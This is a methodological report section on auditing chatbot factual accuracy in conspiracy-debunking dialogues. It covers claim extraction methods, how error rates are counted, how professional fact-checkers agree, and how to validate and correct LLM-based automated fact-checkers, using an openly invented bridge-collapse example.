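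Counting errors also gives a wrong date the same weight as an invented document. If 3% of one chatbot's claims contain small slips in dates, and 0.5% of another's cite documents that don't exist, the first has six times the error rate, but the second is probably more harmful. At 12.5 claims per conversation, the second would cite an invented document in about 6% of conversations.

Auditors can define grades of severity for errors before they start and report a separate rate for each. They could count as serious any false claim that the chatbot's main argument depends on, or that could lead someone to refuse a medical treatment or accuse an innocent person. Combining the grades into one score would hide how common serious errors are, just as a single average over topics hides the differences between topics. Serious errors are presumably rarer than small ones, so showing that their rate is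 below a useful limit takes a larger sample. To show that fewer than one claim in a thousand is seriously wrong, auditors would need to check about 3,000 independent claims and find no serious errors.

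## Turning a conversation into checkable claims

The sample sizes in the previous section count claims, so someone has to split each chatbot reply into separate claims before checking it. If an auditor rated each reply as a whole, a 400-word reply with one invented figure would probably pass as mostly accurate. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) argues for splitting a text before checking it because the correct material around an isolated hallucination hides it.

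The usual procedure has five steps. The auditor, or a language model, splits the text into sentences, removes opinions and advice, adds the context each sentence needs to be understood on its own, separates claims that share a sentence, and records which sentence each claim came from. Most of these steps can change the error rate.

### One paragraph, step by step

The paragraph below is invented, and so are the bridge, the agency and the figures in it. Suppose a participant believes that a property developer blew up the Harrow Bridge to get the land beneath it, and a debunking chatbot replies:

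> I understand why the Harrow Bridge collapse looks suspicious, and it's good that you're asking questions. The bridge fell in March 2019, eleven days after the city council refused to sell the land beneath it. The National Bridge Office, working with the city's own engineers, found that corrosion had eaten away up to 40% of the steel in one main cable. They had warned the council twice. Some witnesses may have mistaken the sound of the snapping cable for an explosion. If someone had planted explosives, the investigators would have found residue, but their report mentions none.

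Splitting this into six sentences is easy. Replies with headings and lists, which were common in the 2024 dialogues, are harder to split because a bullet point can depend on the line that introduces it. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a bullet about "investing in renewable energy sources". The bullet could be advice or a report of what a company has done, and only the report is checkable.

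The next step removes the first sentence, which offers sympathy and praise. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that treating everything as verifiable pulls in examples and hypotheticals, which may penalize a model unfairly. The sentence about the witnesses is harder to handle because it says only that they "may have" misheard, which nobody can show to be false. If an extractor drops the "may", the cautious suggestion becomes an assertion, and a checker could mark the chatbot down for an error it didn't make. But dropping the whole sentence would lose its implied claim that some witnesses reported an explosion, which a checker could look up. Extractors that collect only what a text states outright will miss such claims.

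The auditor then restores the missing context. "It fell" becomes "the Harrow Bridge fell", partly because, as *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025) points out, a search for a sentence whose subject is a bare pronoun misses relevant documents. "They had warned the council twice" can't be safely rewritten, since "they" could mean the agency, the city's engineers or both. If the auditor guesses, the audit may test a claim the chatbot didn't make, but if the auditor sets the sentence aside, nobody checks whether the council had any warning.

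Qualifiers tend to disappear when compound statements are split. A careless split of the third sentence gives "corrosion had eaten away 40% of the steel in the cables". Losing "up to" and "one" makes this claim stronger than the original, and without the source, the checker doesn't know whose report to open. The second sentence needs care too, because the eleven days connect its two halves. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has the model identify the relationships within a sentence before splitting it, to prevent such losses.

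| Sentence | Claims to check |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | The Harrow Bridge fell in March 2019. |
| 2 | The city council refused to sell the land beneath the bridge eleven days before it fell. |
| 3 | The National Bridge Office found that corrosion had eaten away up to 40% of the steel in one main cable [of the Harrow Bridge]. |
| 3 | The city's engineers worked with the National Bridge Office [on the investigation]. |
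| 4 | Set aside, because it is unclear who warned the council |
| 5 | [Implied:] Some witnesses reported an explosion. |
| 6 | The [investigators'] report mentions no explosive residue. |

The last sentence yields one checkable claim, about what the report mentions. The rest of the sentence is an inference that holds only if the investigators tested for residue, and the chatbot never states that they did. So the argument could fail even if all six claims in the table are true.

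The sentence numbers let a checker reread the original before rating a claim, and let a second auditor see what the extractor changed. *Decomposed Entailment* instructs the extracting model to copy claims word for word, because a model that paraphrases may silently correct the mistake the audit is meant to find. Copying word for word conflicts with restoring context, so a reasonable compromise is to keep the chatbot's wording where possible and put additions in square brackets, as in the table.

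### Claimify

Several methods automate this procedure. FActScore (2023) broke long answers into short facts. SAFE (2024) built on FActScore's prompt and added a separate step for restoring context. DnD (2024) did the splitting and restoring in one prompt, and VeriScore (2024) also screened out sentences with nothing verifiable in them. Metropolitansky and Larson of Microsoft Research write that earlier methods either ignored ambiguity or assumed that it could always be resolved. Their method, Claimify, extracts a claim only when there is high confidence in the correct reading of the text.

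Claimify handles one sentence at a time, together with the user's question and some of the neighbouring sentences. A language model first decides whether the sentence contains anything verifiable and removes any opinion mixed in with it. The model then looks for words that could refer to several things and for grammar that allows several readings. Unless a group of readers would probably agree on one interpretation, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any parts that were clear. It should discard "They had warned the council twice" for this reason. Depending on the language model, Claimify discarded between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences this way. It splits the remaining sentences into claims, with inferred context in brackets.

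Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. Three annotators had found a factual claim in 63% of the 6,490 sentences in those answers. The table compares four methods, all using GPT-4o. Its last two columns concern the separate pieces of information within each sentence.

| Method | Claims tested | Claims that follow from the text | Verifiable details captured | Unverifiable details left out |
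|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

Claimify has the best balance, though it still missed about one verifiable detail in eight. Most of its advantage came from screening out unverifiable material. Removing that step lowered its macro F1 score, which combines the last two columns, from 83.7 to 54.4, while removing the check for ambiguity lowered it to 75.9.

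They also tested whether missing context changed the verdict. One of their examples is the claim "John Smith supports government regulations", taken from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. A checker might find that he opposes regulation of something else and wrongly rate the claim false. The researchers wrote a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, searched the web for evidence on both, and had a model judge each. For Claimify, the two verdicts disagreed in 11.5% or 12.5% of cases, depending on the search engine, and the other three methods did about as badly. Some of these disagreements probably come from the search or the automated judge. Still, roughly one verdict in eight changed with the added context, which is a lot for an audit meant to detect an error rate of 1%.

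These results come from a single set of answers to ordinary questions, and persuasive dialogues may be harder to divide into claims. GPT-4o did most of the grading as well as the extracting, though the researchers reviewed samples of its work by hand. Claimify also has no good way to handle a missing date. A claim like "police have found no second gunman" contains no ambiguous word, but in a conversation about a recent shooting it could become false within days.

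### Six kinds of claim

For *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to extract only the specific factual claims from each chatbot message, leaving out opinion, advice and rhetoric. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then sorted the claims into six categories. The table gives the share of each category in the ordinary debunking dialogues, first with GPT-4 and then with GPT-5.2. The examples are shortened from real claims.

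| Category | What it covers | Example | GPT-4 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific empirical | Checkable facts about events, records, people or physical evidence | The Apollo flag had a rod along its top edge | 47.6% | 37.0% |
| Inferential or logical | What would follow if the theory were true | Faking the landing would have required thousands to keep a secret | 4.0% | 16.5% |
| Meta-epistemic | How to weigh evidence and sources | Mistrust of billionaires is not evidence | 3.0% | 3.6% |
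| Moral or political | Judgements about power, justice or harm | Allowing such an attack would be a terrible crime | 6.9% | 1.7% |
| Minimal | Definitions, truisms and background | Federalism divides power between national and state governments | 23.1% | 22.6% |
| General or underspecified | Statements too vague to verify | Governments do hide things, mostly for military reasons | 15.4% | 18.6% |

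GPT-4.1 extracted an average of 26.2 claims from each GPT-4 dialogue, but only 12.5 were specific and empirical. For GPT-5.2, it extracted 42.6, of which 15.8 were specific and empirical. More than half of the extracted claims were therefore not the specific facts GPT-4.1 had been told to look for, so an auditor can't rely on the extraction prompt to do the filtering.

The boundaries between the categories are not sharp. Costello and colleagues wrote the codebook after extracting the claims. Its five categories replaced an earlier version that had mixed advice about evidence with moral judgement. Gemini also labelled each claim without the surrounding conversation. It labelled as "minimal" the claim that Kennedy and later Oswald both went to Parkland Hospital, which anyone can look up. If the chatbot had named the wrong hospital, an audit restricted to specific empirical claims might have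 missed the error.

The jump in inferential claims between the two models also matters, because a fact-checker has little to look up in an argument about what a conspiracy would require. Across both experiments, belief fell about 1.5 points more in conversations where the share of inferential claims was ten percentage points higher, while the share of specific empirical claims had no clear relationship with belief. This is only a correlation, and it was weaker for the number of inferential claims than for their share. But it suggests that fact-checking may leave some of the more persuasive parts of a dialogue unchecked.

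### The denominator

In their 2026 study of debunking and promotion, Costello and colleagues extracted about 35 claims per conversation. Sorting these into the same six categories and keeping only the specific empirical claims that bore on the participant's belief left an average of about 12.5, the figure used in the previous section. If one claim in a typical conversation is false, the error rate for the same text is 2.9% when all 35 claims are counted and 8% when only the 12.5 are.

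The invented paragraph shows how this happens. Suppose the agency's report gives 14% for the corroded cable, not 40%. Then one of the six claims (17%) is false. An extractor that splits the text more finely might add that the city has a council, that the bridge had a main cable, that the bridge stood on land and that explosives can leave residue. These four claims are all true, and they lower the error rate to 10%. The splitting has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson note that a claim about plastic bag bans in California and New York splits into one claim for each state, and could eventually yield "California exists".

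The choice of which claims to count also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 each made one false specific claim per conversation. The error rate across all claims would be 3.8% for GPT-4 and 2.3% for GPT-5.2, so the newer model would look much more accurate just because it wrote more. Across specific claims only, the rates would be 8% and 6.3%. The version of GPT-4 that had to persuade without facts made only 0.7 specific claims per conversation, so an error rate based on them would be almost meaningless.

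The same uncertainty affects the 2024 fact-check. It may have averaged 11.6 claims per conversation, close to the 12.5 specific claims in *Just the Facts*, so perhaps the fact-checker received only the checkable ones. If the 128 claims instead had the same mix as GPT-4's dialogues in that study, only about 61 were specific. Even if the claims were drawn randomly and independently, the false rate could be as high as 4.8% with no false claims found among 61, about twice the 2.3% calculated for all 128.

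Filtering claims can also hide errors. The main accuracy figures in the 2026 study cover only claims that support the model's assigned side. If a debunking chatbot wrongly conceded that investigators had destroyed a document, the figures would exclude that false claim because it supports the conspiracy theory. This filter suits a study of persuasion, but an auditor checking whether the chatbot misinforms people should count false concessions too.

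Auditors can make their results much easier to compare by publishing two error rates, one for all claims and one for specific claims, along with the number of sentences they set aside. They can also report the average number of false claims per conversation, which doesn't fall when a chatbot adds truisms but does depend on how repetitions are counted. *Just the Facts* counted every instance of a claim, so a false figure repeated in three replies would count as three errors, even though the reader has learned only one false thing.

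## How professional fact-checkers rate the claims

A fact-checker can now rate the claims about the Harrow Bridge from the previous section. Newsrooms and independent groups have been rating politicians' statements and internet rumours for years, and Ryan (2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects on 1 June 2026. An auditor can borrow much of their method. The main change is to how the raters work together, because an auditor also needs to measure how often they disagree, in addition to reaching the single verdict a newsroom would publish.

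### From claim to verdict

To check the hypothetical claim that the National Bridge Office found that corrosion had eaten away up to 40% of the steel in one main cable, a fact-checker first looks for the agency's own report. A news story with the same figure is weaker evidence, because its author may have copied the number from another story. The fact-checker finds the figure in the report, reads the surrounding pages to learn which cable the engineers measured and when, and checks whether a later edition changed the figure. The National Press Foundation's *Fact-Checkers Search for Reality* advises using as many neutral sources as possible, and turning to academic experts or nonpartisan bodies when there are no numbers to check. The fact-checker then chooses a verdict and writes down the reason, citing the page that supports it.

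PolitiFact, an American fact-checking website, puts the burden of proof on whoever makes a statement. In a debunking dialogue, the chatbot therefore needs evidence for its denial, just as the believer needs evidence for the accusation. PolitiFact also judges statements on the information available when the speaker made them, so an auditor who follows its method has to record the date of each conversation. If an agency withdrew a statistic in 2021 and a chatbot repeated it in 2024, the claim was already wrong when the chatbot made it, even if the model had learned it from documents that were accurate when published.

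Fact-checking organizations can apply to sign the International Fact-Checking Network's *Code of Principles*, and outside assessors review the applications. An older text of the code, in The Living Library's *International Fact-Checking Network fact-checkers' code of principles*, commits signatories to using the same standard for every fact-check and showing their sources so that readers can verify the findings. *International networks*, a page by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, lists further commitments to explain methods and correct mistakes openly. These commitments don't prescribe a rating scale or a number of raters, so readers can infer little about how someone rated a claim from the term "professional fact-checker" alone.

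### Choosing a scale

The simplest scales have three ratings: true, misleading and false. WRAL's *How we determine Truth-O-Meter ratings* defines the six ratings on PolitiFact's Truth-O-Meter. A "mostly true" statement is accurate but needs clarification, a "half true" one leaves out important details or context, and a "mostly false" one contains some truth but ignores critical facts. "Pants on fire" is for statements that are both false and ridiculous. The table shows how a fact-checker might rate the claim about the cable on both scales, depending on what the agency's report contains.

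| What the report contains | Three ratings | Truth-O-Meter |
|---|---|---|
| A loss of 38% | True | Mostly true |
| A loss of 40% at one spot and under 10% along the rest of the cable | Misleading | Half true |
| A loss of 40% in the first edition, corrected to 14% in the second | Misleading or false | Mostly false |
| A loss of 14%, with no mention of 40% | False | False |

With only three ratings, "misleading" has to cover both a correct figure that lacks context and a figure that the agency has withdrawn. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, a set of experiments on how people judge news articles, sensibly distinguished false claims, which are factually inaccurate, from misleading ones, which take evidence out of context, misrepresent it or omit some of it. But the withdrawn figure fits both definitions. Unsure fact-checkers may also choose "misleading"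 because it feels like a safe middle option. Auditors can make the category more informative by asking for a reason each time, such as missing context, outdated information or exaggeration.

Some recent audits use a veracity score, which runs from 0 (false) to 100 (true). The score can record small differences, but two fact-checkers may give the same claim 60 and 85 without disagreeing about any fact, unless the auditor has defined what the numbers mean. Averages are also hard to interpret, because a hundred claims scored 95 have the same average as 95 true claims and five false ones. A score of 50 could mean that a claim is half right or that the rater could not tell whether it was true.

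### Claims that nobody can settle

Conspiracy theories involve many claims that a fact-checker can neither confirm nor refute. Governments seal records, witnesses die, and people accused of a plot deny it whether or not they took part. If a chatbot writes that nobody on the city council knew about a failing cable, it is making a claim about what a dozen people knew. A fact-checker could test a narrower claim, such as that the council's minutes don't mention the cable.

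Claims that fact-checkers can't verify need their own rating. For 16 of 155 articles in the first experiment of *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, the most common verdict from a panel of professional fact-checkers was "could not determine". Suppose an audit of 100 chatbot claims finds 88 true, two false and ten unverifiable. The share of false claims is then between 2% and 12%. An auditor who drops the unverifiable claims will report 2.2%, and one who counts them as true will report 2%, both at or near the bottom of that range.

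The fact-checker should also record why a claim was unverifiable. A chatbot that confidently asserts something nobody can know has made a mistake, even if the assertion happens to be true. If the evidence exists but the fact-checker ran out of time, the audit is at fault. Some unverifiable claims can be checked later. On 9 April 2021, the fact-checking site Snopes rated as "unproven" a rumour that the rapper DMX had taken a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. Three days later, PolitiFact rated it false.

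### How far fact-checkers agree

The DMX example comes from *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (2023), in which Lee, Xiong and colleagues used software to find claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact had checked between 2016 and August 2022. The two sites gave the same rating to 521 of the 749 claims (69.6%). The researchers read the other 228 pairs and found only one outright contradiction, over whether "anyone" in a newspaper column by the politician Ben Carson meant immigrants or all Americans. In 98 cases the sites used different scales, in 59 they focused on different aspects, in 57 the claims only looked alike, and in 13 Snopes had rated as unproven a claim that PolitiFact rated false.

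Lee and colleagues conclude that agreement between Snopes and PolitiFact is high, which is fair if disagreement means that one site rates a claim true and the other rates it false. But disagreements caused by differences in focus still matter in an audit that reports exact ratings. For example, both sites found that members of Congress had not given themselves a 21% pay rise in 2022, but Snopes rated the claim false and PolitiFact rated it mostly false because lawmakers' office budgets had grown. The two sites also don't work independently, since PolitiFact cited the Snopes article when it checked the DMX rumour.

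Fact-checkers disagree mostly about statements in the middle of the scale. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared PolitiFact's ratings of Donald Trump's statements as president with those of *The Washington Post*, which gives false or misleading statements up to four "Pinocchios". The two agreed almost perfectly about statements that PolitiFact rated "pants on fire", but the number of Pinocchios given to "half true" statements looked random. Across 109 statements, the correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.45, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Yet of the 64 statements that PolitiFact rated true or mostly true, only one appeared in the *Post*'s database of false and misleading claims.

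Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, designed a better test for an audit. They hired three professional fact-checkers to research the same 207 articles, most of which Facebook's software had picked out as widely shared or possibly misleading. The fact-checkers first rated 20 articles as a trial, discussed their differences and got individual feedback, then worked alone on the rest. They could rate an article true, misleading or false, or say that they couldn't tell. All three chose the same category for 49.3% of articles, and two of the three agreed on another 42.0%. On a finer accuracy scale, their ratings had an average correlation of 0.56 for political articles and 0.69 for the others. Discussion during the trial had shown that the differences came from "real, reasoned disagreements" rather than carelessness.

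Fact-checkers would probably agree more often about claims from debunking dialogues than about the articles in this study, because a single claim is simpler than an article and most of the chatbot's claims seem to be plainly true. But the error rate depends on the few doubtful claims, which are probably about as hard to rate as the articles.

### Cohen's kappa

Two raters who call nearly everything true will usually agree, even if neither reads the claims. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for this. It compares the share of claims on which the raters agreed, pₒ, with the share on which they would agree by chance, pₑ, given how often each of them uses each rating:

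κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Suppose that two fact-checkers rate the same 100 claims:

| | Rater B: true | Rater B: not true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: true | 94 | 3 | 97 |
| Rater A: not true | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 96 | 4 | 100 |

They agree on 95 of the 100 claims, so pₒ is 0.95. By chance, both would choose "true" for 0.97 × 0.96 = 0.9312 of the claims and "not true" for 0.03 × 0.04 = 0.0012, so pₑ is 0.9324. Kappa is 0.0176 / 0.0676, or about 0.26. If each rater had instead called half the claims true and they had agreed on only 90, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.8.

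The low kappa in the table partly reflects real disagreement, since the fact-checkers flagged six claims between them but agreed on only one. But when errors are this rare, a single rating can also change kappa completely. If a second fact-checker had rated the 128 claims from 2024 and flagged only the claim the first had flagged, kappa would have been 1. If the second had rated every claim true, the two would have agreed on 99.2% of claims, but kappa would have been 0. For one part of their study, Markowitz and colleagues reported only raw agreement because there were too few matches for chance-corrected figures.

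An auditor can avoid most of the confusion by publishing the full table of ratings along with kappa. Adding suspected false claims also gives the raters more to disagree about, but the auditor then has to exclude those claims from the error rate or adjust for them by weighting.

For three or more raters, researchers use a related measure, Fleiss' kappa. It was 0.38 for the three fact-checkers hired by Allen and colleagues, and 0.42 in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, where usually five professionals rated each article. The professionals in that study often disagreed, and a shortage of errors can't explain much of the low value, because about a third of the articles in the first experiment ended up with a verdict other than true.

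### What makes the ratings credible

This level of disagreement is a good reason to use at least two raters for each claim. Allen and colleagues warned against relying on a single fact-checker to certify that something is true, yet two of them, Pennycook and Rand, later co-wrote the 2024 paper, which relied on one. Checking every claim twice would be slow, though. Fact-checkers in the 2021 study could spend up to half an hour on each article. At that pace, two people would need about 300 hours in total to check the 299 claims required to show a false rate below 1%. To save time, the second rater could check only the claims that the first flagged and a random share of the rest. The random share is needed to catch errors that the first rater missed.

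The raters should work independently. PolitiFact's writers recommend a rating before a panel of at least three editors decides, which probably helps a newsroom stay consistent. But editors who have seen the recommendation may lean towards it, so their agreement would overstate how reliable the ratings are.

Raters also shouldn't know which experimental condition a claim comes from. If they know that the researchers told the model to promote a conspiracy theory, they may look harder for mistakes. Hiding the condition works only partly, because a claim's wording will often reveal its side. The auditor can still mix claims from all conditions and withhold the name of the model and the expected result. Random order also helps. Poynter (2017), which calls rating "an editorial, not a scientific, method", notes that editors' judgement may gradually shift. If they rate all the debunking claims first,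 that shift will look like a difference between conditions.

If the auditor plants false claims to test the raters' attention, the claims should resemble a chatbot's likely errors, such as a real figure attached to the wrong cable, because an absurd claim would catch only a rater who had stopped reading. Twenty planted claims are enough to expose a careless rater, but a fact-checker who catches all 20 could still be missing up to 14% of such errors, by the formula used for the upper bounds earlier in the report.

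For each rating, the fact-checker should record the source, the relevant passage and a short reason, so that others can check the decision. The auditor should also set a rule for disputes before the work starts. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* used the most common verdict, then repeated the analysis with only those false or misleading articles whose verdict would stay the same if one fact-checker changed their mind, which kept four-to-one splits and excluded three-to-two splits. The main finding was that searching online made people more likely to believe false or misleading articles. In the repeated analysis, this effect kept its direction but lost statistical significance in two of the four studies when the researchers used simple true-or-not ratings. An auditor could run the same test on a chatbot by reporting its error rate with and without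 the disputed claims.

### When believers reject the fact-checkers

Even careful ratings may not convince someone who believes in the conspiracy theory. A person who thinks an agency covered up a crime won't accept the agency's report as proof that the chatbot was right. Distrust of fact-checkers is common outside conspiracy circles too. Allen and colleagues cite a Poynter study in which half of Americans, and 70% of Republicans, considered fact-checkers biased.

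A rating can be accurate even if people distrust the fact-checker, and it can still influence them. Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, describes an experiment led by Cameron Martel with more than 14,000 Americans. Warning labels reduced belief in false headlines by nearly 28% and willingness to share them by roughly 25%. Among people with little trust in fact-checkers, the labels still reduced sharing by more than 16%. This is encouraging, but it is easier to ignore a headline than to accept a chatbot's correction of a theory one has believed for years.

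Publishing the evidence lets sceptics check a rating without trusting the rater. This works best if the fact-checker links directly to the source, because telling people to look things up can backfire. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* reports an experiment that tracked participants' searches, in which searching raised the probability of believing a false or misleading article by about 11 percentage points. When people searched for such an article by its headline or web address, 77% of the searches returned at least one unreliable news site, compared with 21% of other searches.

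Auditors can also ask laypeople to rate the claims. Allen and colleagues asked 1,128 Americans to rate the same articles as the professionals, but from only the headline and opening sentence. The average rating from a politically balanced group of 22 people who also saw the publisher's name matched the professionals' average more closely than the individual professionals matched one another. This result may not carry over to debunking dialogues, because a layperson has much less to go on when judging a claim about corrosion in a cable than when judging a sensational headline. The comparison also treats the professionals as the standard, which a sceptic disputes. Democrats agreed with the professionals more than Republicans did, and a sceptic could take that as a sign of bias.

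The stronger argument for lay juries is that people may accept their verdicts. Glauser cites a 2025 study by Martel and colleagues in which both Democratic- and Republican-leaning participants preferred experts to laypeople in general. But they could trust a lay jury as much as experts, or more, if it was large enough, represented both political sides equally, and had discussed the case. Discussion might make the jury less accurate, since averaging opinions works best when their errors are independent. Jurors could write down their ratings before talking, and the auditor could then publish both these independent ratings and the final verdict.

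## Using language models to do the fact-checking

Professional fact-checkers are too slow for the largest audits. Hackenburg and colleagues had 466,769 claims to check for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, their study of chatbots that argue about British politics. At five minutes per claim, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 19 years. A language model with web search checked the claims between 1 April and 18 May 2025, while the last experiment was still running.

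An automated checker also lets auditors compare error rates between models, topics and instructions, which requires checking far more claims than the 128 in the 2024 fact-check. Human checkers can get less careful as they work through a long list of claims, and an automated checker avoids that problem. However, nobody reads most of its ratings, so the audit's accuracy depends on the checker's, which also has to be tested.

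### How an automated checker scores a claim

Hackenburg and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o extract the claims from each message, keeping any dates, places and sources that a checker would need. They then gave the claims, one at a time and without the surrounding conversation, to a version of GPT-4o that can search the web. They prompted it to give each claim a veracity score from 0 to 100, using its own knowledge and trustworthy online sources. It also had to cite its sources and briefly explain the score.

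An earlier example was the invented claim that the National Bridge Office found corrosion in up to 40% of the steel in one main cable of the Harrow Bridge. If the model finds the agency's report and the report gives 14%, the model might score the claim 15. If it finds only a newspaper article that wrongly gives 40%, it might score the claim 90.

The prompt let the model use its own knowledge, so a link next to a score doesn't prove that the score came from the linked page. The answer format also had no option for unverifiable claims, so the model had to score those too, and could reasonably have given them a 50.

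Whether a claim that scores 50 counts as inaccurate depends on the cut-off between accurate and inaccurate claims. Hackenburg and colleagues counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, so a score of exactly 50 counted as inaccurate. Another convention is to count a claim as false only if it scores below 40. Suppose a chatbot makes 100 claims, of which 90 score 95, six score 50 and four score 10. Under the first rule, 10% of the claims are inaccurate, and under the second, 4% are false.

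Using a cut-off can also widen the measured gap between chatbots. In the third experiment, claims by the August 2024 version of GPT-4o averaged 81.8 and those by xAI's Grok-3 averaged 65.7, a gap of 16 points. The shares of claims scoring above 50 were 88.8% and 68.8%, a gap of 20 percentage points. Both comparisons are legitimate, but readers can't compare an average from one audit with a share from another. Auditors can solve this by publishing all the scores, so that others can apply a different cut-off.

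### Comparing the checker with professionals

To test their checker, Hackenburg and colleagues hired two professional fact-checkers, through the KSJ fact-checking project and the freelance marketplace Upwork. The validation sample was 198 messages, all written by the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers chose messages that were evenly spaced in number of claims, from 0 to 10, and in average accuracy, from 0 to 100.

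Each fact-checker counted the claims in a message, scored every claim from 0 to 100 and gave the whole message a score. The researchers averaged the two fact-checkers' scores for each message, and these averages had a correlation of 0.84 with the model's scores (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 0.88). The supplement gives the correlations for each fact-checker.

| Comparison | Number of claims | Accuracy |
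|---|---|---|
| Model and fact-checker A | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Model and fact-checker B | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Model and the average of both | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Fact-checker A and fact-checker B | 0.78 | 0.67 |

The model agreed with each of the two professional fact-checkers on accuracy at least as well as they agreed with each other. This is good evidence that it could stand in for a second professional on messages like these. The evidence is weaker for messages from the other 18 models in the study, since the sample included none of them. The two professionals' accuracy ratings had a correlation of 0.67, so the human standard was also rather uncertain.

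*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) used the AI search engine Perplexity to check statements by chatbots that argued for election candidates. The supplement has sections on validating this checker and on whether the difference in accuracy between pro-Harris and pro-Trump statements held across AI models. Election arguments are hard for any checker to assess. In the paper's published reviews, a referee asked whether the claim that Trump had managed the pandemic effectively is a factual claim at all. A checker limited to numerical scores will score such a claim even though a person could set it aside.

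### What a high correlation can hide

A correlation of 0.84 means that the messages the professionals scored higher also tended to get higher scores from the model. It doesn't show how many false claims the model catches. If the model scored everything 20 points higher than the professionals did, the correlation would be 1, but a claim that the professionals scored 35 would get 55 and count as accurate.

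Comparing scores for whole messages also hides single errors. If a message contains nine claims that deserve a score of 90 and one invented statistic that deserves 0, a checker that accepts the statistic might give the message 90 instead of 81. Nine-point differences in some of the 198 messages would hardly lower the correlation, even though the checker had missed the kind of error an audit is meant to find.

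The way the researchers chose the messages probably raised the correlation too. It is easier to put messages in the right order when some are nearly all false and others nearly all true. Ordinary messages differ less, because most claims are accurate. A standard formula estimates what the correlation would be in a less varied group:

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation in the validation sample, and u is the standard deviation of scores among ordinary messages divided by the standard deviation in the sample. Scores spaced evenly from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of about 29. If the standard deviation among ordinary messages were 15, u would be 0.52, and the correlation of 0.84 would fall to about 0.63. This estimate assumes that the checker is equally precise at every level of accuracy. The correlation could be even lower in debunking dialogues, where nearly all the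 claims seem to be true.

Sampling messages evenly across the range of accuracy was still sensible, because a random sample of 198 might have included few very inaccurate ones, and Hackenburg and colleagues mainly wanted to compare models and prompts. But an auditor who wants to report an error rate needs to know how often the checker is wrong about true claims and about false ones.

### Correcting the error rate

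The sensitivity of a checker is the share of false claims that it flags as false. Its specificity is the share of true claims that it correctly leaves unflagged. If an auditor knows both, a short formula turns the share of flagged claims into an estimate of the true error rate:

true error rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a checker with 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity flags 5% of a chatbot's claims, the true error rate is (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.77, or about 2.6%.

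Out of 10,000 claims, about 260 would be false, and the checker would catch 208 of them and miss 52. It would also wrongly flag 3% of the 9,740 true claims, or about 292. So only 208 of its 500 flags, or 42%, would be right. False alarms outnumber correct flags because the chatbot makes many more true claims than false ones.

The result depends heavily on specificity. The table keeps the flagged share at 5% and the sensitivity at 80%.

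| Specificity | True error rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0% | 0% |
| 96% | 1.3% | 21% |
| 97% | 2.6% | 42% |
| 98% | 3.8% | 62% |
| 99% | 5.1% | 81% |

Telling these rows apart requires a large validation sample. If a checker correctly passes 194 of 200 true claims, its estimated specificity is 97%, with a 95% interval of 93.6% to 98.6%. The true error rate could then be anything from zero to about 4.6%, even if the auditor knew the sensitivity exactly. Estimating specificity to within one percentage point requires about 1,100 true claims.

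Sensitivity is harder to estimate because false claims are rare. A random sample of 1,000 claims from this chatbot would contain about 26 false ones. If the checker caught 21 of them, the interval for its sensitivity would run from 62% to 91%. Auditors can get more false claims by altering true ones, such as by attaching a real figure to the wrong cable. But planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones, since no website repeats them.

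A more practical approach is to have people check part of the checker's work. In the example, they could check all 500 flagged claims and a random 500 of the 9,500 that passed. They would confirm 208 errors among the flagged claims. If they found three errors in the random sample, that would suggest the checker missed about 57 errors among the 9,500, with an interval from 19 to 166. The overall error rate would then be between 2.3% and 3.7%, if the claims are independent and the people make no mistakes.

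If the same people had checked 1,000 random claims without the automated checker, their interval would have been about 1.8% to 3.8%, so the checker improves the estimate only a little. Its larger benefit is that it gives the auditors 211 confirmed errors to study instead of about 26, enough to see whether the chatbot mostly gets dates wrong or mostly invents documents.

The checker's mistakes matter less when comparing chatbots. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it would flag 4.5% of claims from a chatbot with 2% false claims, and 7.6% from one with 6%. It would rank the two correctly, although the threefold difference would look less than twofold. The ranking could be wrong if the checker were stricter with one chatbot than the other, for instance because one writes more vaguely.

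### Tests on politicians' statements and social media posts

Commercial chatbots did poorly when researchers tested them on statements that PolitiFact had already rated. They did better when someone selected relevant evidence for them, which suggests that much of the difficulty is finding the right evidence.

Auditors of debunking dialogues could give the checker a library of official reports, court records and good histories of the most common conspiracy theories. The library would work best for old and popular theories, where chatbots probably make the fewest mistakes anyway. It would also give whoever compiles it a lot of influence over the ratings.

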